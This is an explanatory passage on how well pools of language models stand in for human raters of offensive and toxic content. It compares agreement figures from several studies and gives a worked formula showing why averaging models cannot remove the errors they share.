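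The pool's votes were still much more one-sided than the people's. A value of 0.250 corresponds to a vote of about 85/15, while a two-to-one vote among three people has a value of 0.444. The result may also depend on why people disagree. Rewriting the instructions for one task raised agreement between the people from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the people. Unclear instructions can confuse both people and models, but models may not share the personal sensitivities that divide people over offensive posts.

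Two models show a similar pattern on MD-Agreement, which does consist of harmful content. The rates at which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 flagged tweets imply that they disagreed on at most 25% of the tweets on which all five raters agreed, and on at least 32% of those that split the raters three to two. But averaging their answers would have estimated the level of offence less accurately than using GPT-4o alone. On tweets that two of five raters found offensive, the two models' average flagging rate is 58%, much further from the raters' 40% than GPT-4o's rate.

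Averaging models' ratings removes errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The answers were not harmful content. On the two more subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement among the people.

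The study reports its comparisons as angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. The table gives the approximate correlation with the average rating of two people. The last column gives the calculated correlation for five people, assuming they agree with each other as much as the study's three raters did.

| Criterion | One model | Five models | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
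| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

On both subjective criteria, five models predicted human ratings less well than one person did. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such models would not match one person, assuming that each added model's gain is a steadily shrinking proportion of the previous gain. If the models' errors behave like those of ordinary raters, the gains shrink more slowly. An unlimited pool would then roughly match one person on language and slightly beat one person on made-up content, but it would still be far behind five people.

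Disagreement between models can therefore be informative even when their average is wrong. Suppose that every model in a pool is stricter than the crowd. The models will split most evenly on posts that perhaps 30% of people find offensive, and nearly all of them will flag posts that divide people evenly. Their disagreement still separates borderline posts from obviously harmless ones, but the share of models that flag a post will be higher than the share of people who find it offensive, and the posts that divide people most may look uncontroversial.

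Amin and colleagues tested pooling on toxicity. Their dataset has 120 online comments, each with ratings from at least 50 members of the group it targeted. Each model estimated the percentage of a group that would find a comment toxic, and the researchers averaged the estimates. For k estimates, the expected squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where the bias is the average error, V is the variance of single estimates around their own average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose the bias is 10 points, the standard deviation is also 10 points and γ is 0.7. One estimate then has a typical error of about 14 points, five have an error of 13, and no number of estimates brings it below 13.

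In experiments, repeating the question to one model helped little because its answers hardly varied, and raising the temperature also brought limited gains. Combining large models from different families gave modestly lower error than the models had individually, but the combinations were often worse than the best single model. One model predicted women's ratings about as accurately as the average of three to five women's own ratings did. That is useful when ratings are scarce, but an average of so few ratings is still noisy. For toxicity, a team would probably gain more from using a few posts with many ratings each to find its most accurate model than from adding more models to a pool.
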